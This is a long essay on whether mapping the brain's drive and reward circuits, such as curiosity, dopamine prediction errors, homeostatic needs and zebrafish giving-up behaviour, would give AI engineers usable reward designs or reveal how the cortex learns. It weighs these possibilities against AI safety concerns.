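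Some of the most usable findings about curiosity come from behaviour alone. Human infants attend longest to events that are neither very predictable nor very surprising, and *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* extends this finding to monkeys. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether monkeys would also act to produce such events. Without any reward, Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game like hide-and-seek in which two buttons made a puppet appear. The puppet's position varied more with one button than with the other. When the difference was large enough to notice, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the button with moderate variation, whether the other button was more predictable or less.

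An engineer could easily turn the simplest reading of the monkeys' behaviour into a bonus of u(1 − u), where u is uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. This bonus is zero at both ends and highest in the middle, so an agent could get stuck watching a noisy TV with a moderate amount of static. Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward avoids this problem, so engineers already have a better design. But the monkeys may be following a better rule that would produce the same behaviour in a short game.

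### Where the brain detects novelty

To recognise something as new, a brain has to compare it with what it has met before, and most of that record is in the regions that learn. The monkey experiment seems to fit this. *Novelty seeking for novelty's sake* (Wang, Eldridge and Richmond, 2022), a commentary on the experiment, describes the temporal cortex as handling the sensory side of novelty and the zona incerta as using the result to guide the eyes. *Brain Networks Sensitive to Object Novelty, Value, and Their Combination*, an imaging study of two monkeys, also found strong responses to novelty in the front part of the temporal cortex. If this is right, a map of the deep structures would show how the brain directs the eyes towards new things but not how it detects that they are new.

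The evidence from brain damage is more mixed. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that animals with damage to the hippocampus or the perirhinal cortex, both in the temporal lobe, still turn towards new things (orienting), although their recognition memory suffers. They infer that these areas assess novelty for memory and aren't needed for orienting. Damage to the cortex more generally does tend to disrupt orienting. Since Wang and colleagues distinguish orienting from novelty-seeking, an animal could need the temporal lobe for novelty-seeking but not for orienting.

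The brain also doesn't confine novelty signals to one place. In a macaque study described by Modirshanechi and colleagues, all 22 regions examined had at least a few neurons that responded more strongly to surprising images, or to images that were both new and surprising. In mice, novelty affects smell neurons only one connection away from the receptors in the nose. The locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus, has cells that respond to any new thing in less than 150 milliseconds. These cells might detect some simple kinds of novelty themselves, or they might receive novelty signals from elsewhere.

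In an exchange with a reader, Byrnes preferred to count the circuitry that turns signals from the cortex into reward as part of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko likewise list curiosity among the drives encoded in the steering subsystem. Novelty could still be detected in the cortex, because both views concern what makes it motivating. Anatomists usually place the zona incerta in neither the hypothalamus nor the brainstem, so a project that mapped only those two regions would need to define them broadly to include it.

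The detector may also be too simple to be much use to an engineer. Many neurons in the visual parts of the cortex fire less as a sight becomes familiar. If 1,000 of them fire ten times a second on average for a new picture and six times a second for a familiar one, a connection that added up their activity would carry 10,000 impulses a second for the new picture and 6,000 for the familiar one. The genome could specify such a connection without specifying which neurons represent a bird or a face, so novelty would not pose the grounding problem that Marblestone raises about shame. The novelty signal would be a by-product of learning, and almost any artificial network that learns can provide something similar, as RND shows.

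If the brain works this way, the cortex supplies a crude "this is new" signal and the deep structures determine how much it matters. A whole-brain map like the one Marblestone and Payne propose would include both parts. But the novelty detector would be in the cortex, which Byrnes hopes researchers will understand last.

### What an engineer could use

So far, neuroscientists have mostly taken formulas for curiosity from computing rather than supplied them. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) fitted people's choices with a reinforcement-learning model that gave unfamiliar options a bonus. It found that activity in the ventral striatum, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, followed this bonus. People whose choices implied a larger bonus also showed stronger activity related to it. This is good evidence that the brain has something like a novelty bonus,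 but the researchers needed the formula before they could look for the bonus.

Circuit studies may have more to offer on how drives compete. Heimel says his group's work could help explain "how curiosity sometimes wins over the urge for security". In an artificial agent, the competition might look like this:

r = e + w·n − v·d

where e is the ordinary reward, n is novelty, d is estimated danger, and w and v are weights. Stimulating the mouse's zona incerta is a little like increasing w. A single good value of w would not be much of a discovery, because developers could try ten values for each weight in a hundred training runs, which is affordable for a small agent. And a mouse's weights suit an animal that owls eat.

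A rule for changing the novelty weight, w, would be more valuable. Punjwani and Goldblum had to lower theirs on a schedule fixed in advance, whereas animals appear to adjust theirs as they go. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine released in the back of the striatum makes animals avoid a new object, perhaps depending on how threatening each animal judges it to be. But nobody has turned these findings into an equation that gives the right weight for a new situation.

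Neuroscience has even less to offer on when in development curiosity should be strong. The mouse experiments in *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* (2023) link the loss of novelty-seeking in old age to lower activity in midbrain dopamine neurons. But Byrnes's suggestion that an AGI needs curiosity mainly at the start of training is about early learning. The decline in old mice may also be mere deterioration, in which case there would be no reason to copy it. A useful timetable would have to come from recordings of young animals as they learn, and it would still be specific to how that species develops.

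Engineers can use the mere fact that animals have a drive to explore, but psychologists established it early in the twentieth century, when they saw rats ignore food to explore an unfamiliar place.

Engineers most need help with deciding what an AI should be curious about, and research on curiosity circuits has so far revealed little about that. In mice, the zona incerta is involved in investigating both objects and other mice, so it looks like a general-purpose drive that depends on other parts of the brain to choose the target. A map of all its inputs might show, for instance, that an innate detector for other mice has a special connection to it. That would hint at how evolution keeps animals from wasting their curiosity on things that don't matter to them, and it is the most plausible way for engineers to learn something new from a map.

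### From wiring to a rule

Even a complete list of connections leaves much of the computation open. Imagine a neuron with two inputs, one active when something is new and the other when the surroundings are safe. It fires if

x_new + x_safe > θ

where each input is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. If the threshold θ is 1.5, the neuron fires only for new things in safe places. If θ is 0.5, it fires for anything new, however dangerous the place, and also in every safe place where nothing is new. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. The size of a connection gives some idea of its strength, but researchers usually have to record from living cells to learn when they fire.

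Chemistry can also change what a circuit does without changing its connections. The zona incerta responds to ghrelin, a hunger hormone from the gut, and a connectome would not show the hormone arriving. Some of the cells that Ahmadlou and colleagues identified use TAC1, the gene for substance P and related neuropeptides. These signalling molecules can spread beyond the point of contact between two neurons and alter how other cells respond. Research on hunting and on novelty also implicates the same kind of connection to the midbrain, so someone who had only the wiring couldn't tell which drive it served.

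Getting from a circuit to a design would take several kinds of work:

1. Switch the cells on and off to find out whether they affect curiosity or merely movement, appetite or arousal.
2. Record them in many situations to learn what their activity represents.
3. Identify their inputs, including hormones and neuropeptides, and work out how the cells combine them.
4. Write down a rule and check that it predicts what animals do in situations that played no part in devising it.
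5. Give the rule to an artificial agent and compare it with RND or learning progress after equal amounts of experience.

Ahmadlou, Ogasawara and their teams did much of the first two and some of the third. A connectome would help most with the third, because it could reveal inputs nobody had thought to look for. None of the circuit experiments described here tested a new rule in an artificial agent, so they don't show whether such a rule would make an agent more capable than the formulas engineers already use.

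The most specific design idea from the circuit work probably comes from mice, in which a brief look and a thorough inspection appear to be separate. A developer could have an agent look briefly at everything new and use a second signal to decide what to inspect closely. This might save a lot of computation, but a competent engineer could think of it without studying mouse brains. On present evidence, the curiosity part of a drive map would give AI developers some hints about how to balance and direct a curiosity bonus they can already write, but they would still have to find the rule for doing so by experiment.

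## What earlier research on brain reward signals gave AI

In the best-documented cases where AI and neuroscience share an idea about reward, engineers had the idea first and neuroscientists later found something like it in the brain. Neuroscientists have studied reward in the brain for much longer than they have studied curiosity circuits. If mapping drive circuits would reveal the drives in a form engineers could use, one might expect those earlier discoveries about reward to have improved AI.

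### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. A learner that checks its predictions of future rewards against the actual rewards has to wait for them to arrive and remember what each prediction was based on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait by checking each prediction against the next one.

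Let V̂(t) be the learner's estimate at time t of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A good estimate should equal the reward now plus the discounted estimate a moment later. The gap between them is the TD error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

Suppose a light comes on, juice worth 1 follows one step later, and γ is 0.9. The learner already expects 1 at the moment of the juice, but it predicts only 0.5 when it sees the light. The error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the learner corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error, the prediction rises to 0.54. After many repetitions it settles at 0.9, where the error is zero.

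Researchers disagree about how much temporal-difference (TD) learning owes to animal studies. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) call its development "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. They stress second-order conditioning, in which a cue becomes attractive because it predicts another cue. TD learning explains this because a rise in predicted reward produces a positive prediction error even when no reward arrives.

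Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, thinks animal experiments were a fairly weak inspiration for TD learning. He compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper with their 1990 chapter. Both rely on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning, which they had developed in between by clarifying the engineering problem. He argues that if the experiments had been a powerful guide, they would have led to the algorithm in 1981. He may underrate them, since puzzling results can guide years of work without directly revealing the solution. But the experiments were on behaviour, and Sutton and Barto didn't need to know which neurons were involved.

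The evidence from neurons came later. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect juice after a signal, such as a light. The neurons' activity matched the TD error in three situations. In the table, the prediction just before the light is 0 because no earlier cue predicts it.

| Situation | Dopamine neurons | TD error in the example |
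|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Burst at the juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Trained monkey sees the light, then gets juice | Burst at the light, no response to the juice | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 at the light; 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice |
| Trained monkey sees the light, but no juice comes | Burst at the light, then a dip exactly when the juice was due | 0.81 at the light; 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 when the juice was due |

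This theory became one of the most successful in neuroscience, and researchers were still testing its details decades later. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found that the dopamine response shifts gradually in time during learning, as the TD error does (Medical Xpress, 2022). But engineers had been using TD learning for years before Schultz and colleagues published their review, and by 1995 a TD program was playing backgammon at an expert level.

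The theory also doesn't explain what makes juice rewarding. Schultz and colleagues list what a brain would need to compute the error, starting with access to a measure of reward, r(t), which their model takes as given. A drive map is supposed to explain how the brain produces that measure.

### Experience replay in the Atari agent

People who think neuroscience has helped AI often cite the agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. It used experience replay, which means that it stored what it saw, what it did and what happened next, and later trained on random samples from this store. Successive moments in a game are very similar, and learning from them in order can make a network unstable. Replay mixes old experiences with new ones and lets the agent learn from each more than once.

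Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" this technique. According to these theories, the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns more slowly. All four worked at DeepMind, so they were well placed to know what its engineers had in mind, but they were also arguing that AI researchers should pay more attention to neuroscience.

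The dates don't support the stronger version of the claim. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin was already using experience replay, under that name, in 1992, and the earliest paper that Hassabis and colleagues cite for the memory theory is from 1995. Neuroscience may still have persuaded DeepMind's engineers to build replay into their agent. Writing in *Asterisk*, Marblestone more cautiously calls the agent "in part a digital echo" of hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning.

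Even if the idea of replay came entirely from studying the brain, replay is a way of learning from rewards and doesn't determine what they should be. The Atari agent's reward came from the game's score.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Standard TD learning predicts an average. If a mouse gets either nothing or 10 drops of water, with equal probability, the prediction settles at 5 drops, an amount it never receives. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a method for learning the whole range of possible rewards. Later versions do this with many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises.

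Suppose a predictor multiplies positive errors by α⁺ and negative errors by α⁻. For the mouse's water, its prediction V stops moving when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards:

½ α⁺(10 − V) = ½ α⁻V, so V = 10 α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A predictor that weights positive and negative errors equally settles at the usual 5. An optimistic predictor, which weights positive errors nine times as heavily, settles at 9, and a pessimistic one, with the opposite weights, settles at 1. If 5 drops then arrive, the optimistic predictor has an error of −4 and the pessimistic one has an error of +4. Together, the predictors describe the range of outcomes. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, report that methods of this kind can at least double the performance of deep-learning systems.

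The DeepMind group then looked for the same pattern in mice. They approached Clara Starkweather, who had already recorded dopamine neurons in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard (Harvard Gazette, 2020). In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they got 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly more than usual and 10 significantly less. Neurons that responded more steeply to better-than-expected rewards also tended to need a larger reward before they fired more than usual, as the theory predicts. Most mice had too few recorded neurons to analyse separately, but the mouse with the most showed the same diversity among its neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar results from single neurons in monkeys.

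Here neuroscience took the idea from AI. In the DeepMind post *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) say that the finding validates the algorithm and increases their confidence that AI research is on the right track. But by then AI researchers had spent years improving distributional methods because those methods scored well on Atari games.

Starkweather's recordings existed before the DeepMind group asked about them, but researchers needed a theory from AI to think of this test. Gershman thinks this is typical, because researchers can't find a principle of computation in brain data without first having some idea of what kind of structure to look for. A map of drive circuits could be public for years before anyone knew what to look for in it.

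### Rewards that depend on bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that reinforcement-learning models of the brain don't explain how it constructs reward in the first place. They propose that reward is the reduction of a bodily need. Their theory describes the body's state with variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value h*. The overall drive is the distance from the ideal:

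D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m determine how quickly large deviations become urgent. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When there is only one variable, and n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. A bite of food that moves a very hungry animal from a deviation of 3 to 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. The same bite gives a reward of 1 if it moves the animal from a deviation of 1 to the ideal, and −1 if the animal is already full, because it overshoots the ideal.

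Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising these rewards also minimises its discounted deviation from the ideal state, provided it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in reward shaping, so only the first and last states affect the total. An agent could then starve all day without penalty if it ate in the evening.

Their theory also explains how animals can learn to prevent a need. In one experiment, a cue came before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward also learned to respond to the cue by raising its temperature, which offset the effect of the alcohol.

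Keramati and Gutkin based their idea on an older psychological theory of drive reduction, which they combined with reinforcement learning, and not on the wiring of the hypothalamus. Their theory has since been used mainly in biology. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, uses artificial agents to model how animals eat. An engineer could use the formula to keep a robot's battery charged and its motors cool without a map of the brain.

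A map might be more useful for social needs. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. The same formula could describe this drive if h stands for recent company. But it doesn't specify how the mouse's brain measures company, which an engineer would need to know to copy the drive.

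### Fruit flies and songbirds

The fruit fly is the closest thing to a test of what a complete map can do, because researchers have a wiring diagram of its whole brain. Marblestone says the fly's 20 or so kinds of dopamine neuron respond to combinations of features of its internal state and have some ability to detect external cues. He doesn't name any AI method that came from the map.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a connectome quickly helps engineers design better rewards, because the fly's whole-brain map is recent, flies have few of the drives that interest AI researchers, and we can't tell from the wiring alone what each neuron responds to.

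For songbirds, neuroscientists know more about what the dopamine signal means, since it depends on how well a note matches the remembered song. The simplest engineering version is

r = E_expected − ‖a − m‖

where a is the sound the bird produced, m is the remembered sound, the double bars measure the mismatch, and E_expected is the mismatch the bird has come to expect. Engineers already train simulated bodies with rewards for matching recorded human movements, so the basic idea isn't new to them. Nor is the bird's habit of switching off the signal in front of a mate, since AI developers can turn off learning when they put a system to use.

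It is harder to explain how the bird knows which sounds to remember. A bird that memorised the sound of a passing lorry would learn a useless song, even though its error signal worked well. An innate preference for the right kind of tutor would be useful to copy in AI, but research on how dopamine responds during practice doesn't explain that preference.

### Simulated zebrafish

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, did turn findings about a brain circuit into a drive for an artificial agent. They started from an experiment on zebrafish larvae, which normally swim against a current to stay in place. If experimenters hold a larva still and show it moving stripes, it seems to drift backwards however hard it swims. The larva gives up for a while and then tries again. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues traced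 the giving up to a circuit in the hindbrain:

1. Neurons that release noradrenaline signal that swimming has failed.
2. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, accumulate these signals as calcium builds up inside them.
3. When the calcium reaches a critical level, the astrocytes activate inhibitory neurons that stop the swimming.

Keller and colleagues built a simulated fish from six linked segments and gave it vision about as sharp as a zebrafish's. They first trained it in water where swimming worked. There it learned to predict what it would see after each movement, and the researchers froze these predictions as a memory of normal conditions. They then fixed the fish's head in place and let it learn new predictions. The drive depends on the mismatch between the two sets:

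ε_t ∝ ‖μ_new − μ_old‖²

r_t = |ε̂_t − ε_t|

Here μ_new and μ_old are the new and old predictions, and ε̂_t is a running average of the mismatch. The agent is rewarded whenever the mismatch departs from its average, in either direction, and is penalized for effort. The mismatch is large when the agent swims while fixed in place and small when it rests, so the agent keeps switching between the two. The mismatch corresponds to the noradrenaline neurons, and the running average corresponds to the astrocytes.

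The researchers compared this agent with others that had standard curiosity bonuses, including RND and learning progress. The others ended up either always swimming or always resting, while the new agent alternated between the two as real fish do. The researchers also compared the new agent's internal activity with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, pairing each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best. The agent accounted for nearly all of the activity that any model could be expected to explain.

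The similarity in behaviour is not very surprising, because Keller and colleagues designed the drive to produce it. During the first stage of training, they also rewarded the agent for resting once it regained its position. The match with brain activity is more impressive, since simpler models did worse. But it covers only the moments around a change in behaviour, when activity is almost the same from one fish to another. Choosing the best unit for each cell also makes a good match easier to find.

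Keller and colleagues showed that the agent was more like a zebrafish, but they didn't test whether it could learn a useful task faster or do it better. They suggest that the mechanism could help artificial agents abandon strategies that don't work. That could be valuable, because curiosity bonuses still don't reliably make an agent stop when it should. But this drive also makes the agent retry a failed action from time to time. That makes sense for a fish, because conditions may change, but a program facing a permanently locked door would waste its time.

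The work shows that research on a brain circuit can produce a formula engineers could try. The formula depended on recording and manipulating living cells, and a connectome wouldn't have shown calcium building up in the astrocytes. Keller and colleagues also needed existing work on learning-progress rewards, which they adapted by freezing the older set of predictions.

### How much the record can show

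None of these cases shows that knowledge of a brain's reward circuits made an AI system more capable. This is weak evidence against the premise that a map would give engineers usable drives, because most of the research concerned how the brain uses a reward signal once it has one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that the vast majority of reinforcement-learning theories don't deal with the physiological origins of reward. Nobody has had a full account of how a mammal's brain computes its rewards, so engineers have had no chance to benefit from one.

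Vision research shows that studying the brain's structure can help AI. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex, and his design led to the convolutional networks that came to dominate computer vision. Gershman accepts that the recordings inspired the network, but points out that it used identical detectors at every position in an image, although real cells vary in size and shape. This greatly reduced the number of connections the network had to learn. Fukushima's success suggests that engineers might benefit from a drive map without copying it accurately, perhaps by using a rough sketch of how a few signals fit together.

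A map could also speed up AI by confirming an idea that engineers already have. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have good reason to keep trying to improve it. Gershman agrees that the brain can guide engineers in this way. The confirmation of distributional reinforcement learning in the brain came too late to make much difference, but evidence that the brain rewards learning progress, for instance, might persuade a company to spend far more on a method it had neglected.

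Safety researchers also have reason for doubt, since decades of research on reward in the brain haven't produced a humane reward function. But engineers could invent TD learning without a brain map because they could state the problem precisely and test their solutions. They can't yet do that for compassion, so biology may help more there than it did with prediction or curiosity.

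## Whether mapping drive circuits also reveals how the cortex learns

Researchers mapping the brain's drive circuits could bring AGI closer even without finding any useful drives, if their work also showed how the cortex learns. Byrnes thinks AI lacks a learning algorithm more than anything else, so on his view this would be the worst thing to reveal. But he doesn't expect the mapping to reveal much about how the cortex learns.

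He starts with two questions about any reinforcement learner: how it learns from reward, and how it computes the reward. He thinks scientists can study these almost independently. To find out how a rat learns from reward, an experimenter needs something rats like and something they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks, but doesn't need to know why rats like cheese. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none directly on how it computes reward.

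The cheese example shows that people can study learning without understanding drives. The worry about mapping is that studying drives could reveal how learning works, and hunger is a better example for that question. Scientists have studied the hunger circuits of the hypothalamus closely because of obesity, and they still don't know how the cortex learns.

Compassion may be harder than hunger to explain without also explaining some learning. In Byrnes's theory, compassion depends on thought assessors, so explaining it would require working out roughly how those assessors learn. But they learn by correcting their errors, a simple method that engineers have used for decades. Working that out would not explain how the cortex builds its model of the world.

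Byrnes would like scientists to understand the drives before the cortex. He would also like them to understand the cortex as late as possible, to give safety researchers more time. He considered what else might change during a delay, including geopolitics, computer security and chip prices, and found no strong reason to prefer an earlier or later date. But he expects the cortex to be easier to understand than the hypothalamus, because the cortex has a fairly uniform structure and the hypothalamus is a collection of special cases.

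### What a wiring map records

In 2023, Byrnes asked whether better connectomics would make the arrival of AGI go better or worse. Starting from his division of the brain into two subsystems, he argued roughly as follows:

1. In a region that learns, a map of the connections mainly records what one animal has learned. It gives only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it.
2. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of built-in circuits, each with its own job and its own way of doing it. A map of those connections records the design itself.
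3. Scientists have already published probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, but they have rarely bothered to measure steering circuits that don't matter to a well-studied disease.
4. Cheap and plentiful wiring data should therefore help research on drives a great deal and research on the cortex only slightly.

The claim about learned connections is the least obvious, and a small example may help. Suppose a connection has strength w, and the animal does best when w is 0.8. One brain measures its error and corrects a tenth of it each time:

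Δw = 0.1 × (0.8 − w)

Another brain changes w at random and keeps the change if more reward follows. Both brains end up with w near 0.8, so measuring the connection afterwards wouldn't show which method each had used. The difference matters a lot to an engineer, because with millions of connections to adjust, random changes take far longer. Most of them have little to do with whether the reward went up.

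Wiring puts some limits on the cortex's learning algorithm. If the brain sends each neuron its own error signal, those signals need a route, and a map could show whether one exists. But Byrnes expects little from more maps of the cortex because neuroscientists already know its general layout well.

The best evidence that wiring maps can find innate circuits comes from flies. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the work, reports that a small portion of a fly's neurons underlies behaviours that differ between the sexes. According to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, about 90% of the neurons found only in males use doublesex or fruitless, two genes that help control sexual development. By comparing a male map with a female one, researchers could pick out circuits that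 the genome specifies.

That method works because male and female flies are alike in most other ways. Marblestone and Payne use similar reasoning when they choose mammals with contrasting social lives, but voles and mole-rats also differ in many other ways. If every animal in a species has a drive, as with hunger, there is no animal without it to compare.

Byrnes would also like the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors. He would prefer maps of human brains because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

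### Where the two subsystems meet

Some parts of the brainstem exist to deliver training signals to the regions that learn. One is the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, whose dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward. Another is the inferior olive, which sends similar error signals to the cerebellum. A complete map of the brainstem would include both, so it would show which parts of the learning subsystem get which signals.

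A recent study of the locus coeruleus, the brainstem nucleus that responds quickly to new things, suggests how much such a map might reveal. Neuroscientists used to think this nucleus broadcast one message to the whole brain. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes how researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle imaged almost 35,000 of its neurons across many mice and compared their routes with their activity. Neurons in the upper part connect mainly to the cortex and forebrain, and they became active when mice changed their choices after a bad outcome. Neurons in the lower part connect to the brainstem and spinal cord, and they affect whether the animal engages with its surroundings at all. One neuron had 70 centimetres of fibre, which supplied a large volume of cortex but did not reach the cerebellum, brainstem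 or spinal cord.

This knowledge about the learning algorithm came from mapping part of the steering subsystem. Engineers may find such knowledge useful. In *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) modelled the spread of error signals on the way chemicals like noradrenaline spread through brain tissue. Only some neurons in their artificial networks get direct feedback about errors. The error signal then diffuses to nearby neurons, which learn from its local concentration. This improved learning on three benchmark tasks.

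The two questions overlap where the subsystems meet. If Marblestone is right that the brain has many training signals for different areas, a list of where those signals go would partly answer both questions. But a map of the routes doesn't show what a cortical neuron does with a signal, which is probably the harder half of the problem. A wiring diagram also wouldn't show the diffusion that Barretto-Bittar and colleagues imitated.

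The extra risk is smaller still because, as Byrnes complains, researchers interested in learning already study these parts of the brainstem. A drive-mapping project would give them more detail about regions they know fairly well, and would give everyone else a first good look at the rest of the brainstem.

### Tools that work on any tissue

A technique that makes it cheaper to map the hypothalamus also makes it cheaper to map the cortex. A funder might choose which tissue its own project maps, but it can't control how other laboratories use the technique. How much this matters depends on how much connectomics still needs to improve.

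Mapping is furthest along in flies. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced that Google and the Janelia Research Campus had finished mapping the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest complete map by number of neurons. The biggest finished map of mammalian wiring covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* says that map took more than 150 scientists over seven years. A Harvard-led centre is now working on ten cubic millimetres in and around the mouse hippocampus. A whole mouse brain is 50 times larger than that, according to the centre's NIH grant record, *BRAIN CONNECTS*.

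| Animal and region | Size | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, male, brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 neurons | Finished, after years of human checking |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | One of the few vertebrate brains small enough to map whole with current methods | Preliminary data public; fully checked map on the way |
| Mouse, part of the visual cortex | About 1 mm³ | Published in 2025 |
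| Mouse, hippocampus and surroundings | 10 mm³ | Grant runs to August 2028 |
| Human, whole brain | 86 billion neurons | Out of reach, according to Januszewski and Jain |

Both mouse projects deal with regions that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. For the hypothalamus, researchers can look up cell types and their positions in the Allen Institute's *ABC Atlas*, which covers the whole mouse brain, but they have no comparably detailed map of which cells connect to which.

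The Harvard centre is one of 11 projects in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme. Google Research, a partner in the centre's work, puts the programme's cost at $150 million. Marblestone and Payne want to map five entire brains for the same sum. That would require mapping to become much cheaper, which would also benefit laboratories that study the cortex.

Progress has been slower than some people hoped. In 2023, Byrnes thought it "not crazy to hope for" whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, if all went well. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory behind an early fly map told him that even a whole mouse brain within a decade was somewhat optimistic, and that the main bottleneck was correcting the software's mistakes by hand. So far, the engineer's view looks more accurate. Januszewski and Jain still list human checking as a major expense,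 though their newer software makes fewer errors. Funding is also uncertain. In 2025, The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that groups working with Harvard had lost their federal grants. The NIH programme is supposed to last ten years, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists deadlines for new applications in July 2026 and February 2027.

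People who want to build AI are already interested in maps of the cortex. A US intelligence research agency partly funded the visual cortex map through a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions Flourish, a company with about $500 million. One of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data at several scales to discover the brain's core algorithm. Companies like that would quickly take up a cheaper mapping method.

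The same post argues that research on whole brain emulation is harmful by default. An emulation is a computer program that thinks and behaves as a human brain would, over months and years as well as seconds. The post's author would welcome a finished emulation because it would be a person, with a person's values. But finishing one is extremely hard, and partway there, researchers would have accurate models of some parts of the brain, or the tools to make them. AI companies could take the parts that helped intelligence and leave out the parts that make people humane. The author thinks that a project which solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and that most projects would end up in that range. On this view, previous research may have contributed little to AI only because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet.

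The post makes a partial exception for connectomics. The author can "a little bit believe" that a project would help more than it harms if it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm. The author remains doubtful because a method for copying a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. The author isn't a neuroscientist and says these opinions are mostly recent.

Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI, and that somebody would probably do so before anyone emulated a brain. But he treats mapping a brain and simulating one as separate jobs, and he hopes for the map but is pessimistic about the simulation. If he is right that a map of the cortex reveals little about how it learns, then cheaper maps of the cortex do little harm. The objection about tools succeeds only if someone could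 extract a learning algorithm from the data.

### Wiring combined with activity

A wiring map alone may be a poor guide to learning, but researchers can combine it with recordings of the neurons' activity. One example comes from the elephantnose fish, which produces weak electric pulses and senses electric fields. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University mapped part of the fish's hindbrain and combined the map with other information to produce the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far.

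The circuit solves a simple problem. Each of the fish's own pulses sets off its electric sense, and the fish has to ignore this in order to notice anything else. As Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, explain, the command to produce a pulse also goes to the sensory neurons, which learn to use it to cancel the expected response. The learning rule has roughly this form:

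Δw = −η · x · y

where x is the activity of a fibre that carries the command, y is the activity of the sensory neuron, w is the fibre's effect on that neuron, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose each pulse raises y by 1, the fibre's activity is also 1, and η is 0.1. At first w is 0, so y is 1 and w falls to −0.1. On the next pulse y is only 0.9, and w falls to −0.19. It eventually settles at −1, where the neuron no longer responds to the fish's own pulse. Signals that don't keep time with the pulses still get through.

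Biologists knew this rule long before they had the map. *An Internal Model Architecture for Novelty Detection* described it in 2012. In this simplified version, the finished wiring would show a connection with an effect of −1, but finding out how the connection reached that value would take recordings from living cells. The map added an account of how the rule works in the full circuit.

The fish's learning circuit is in the hindbrain, which includes part of the brainstem, and it closely resembles the cerebellum. This is a problem for the view that the brainstem contains no learning worth hiding. A thorough map of a mammal's brainstem might reveal learning circuits too. But engineers have little to gain from the fish's learning rule, since they have long used similar methods to cancel noise.

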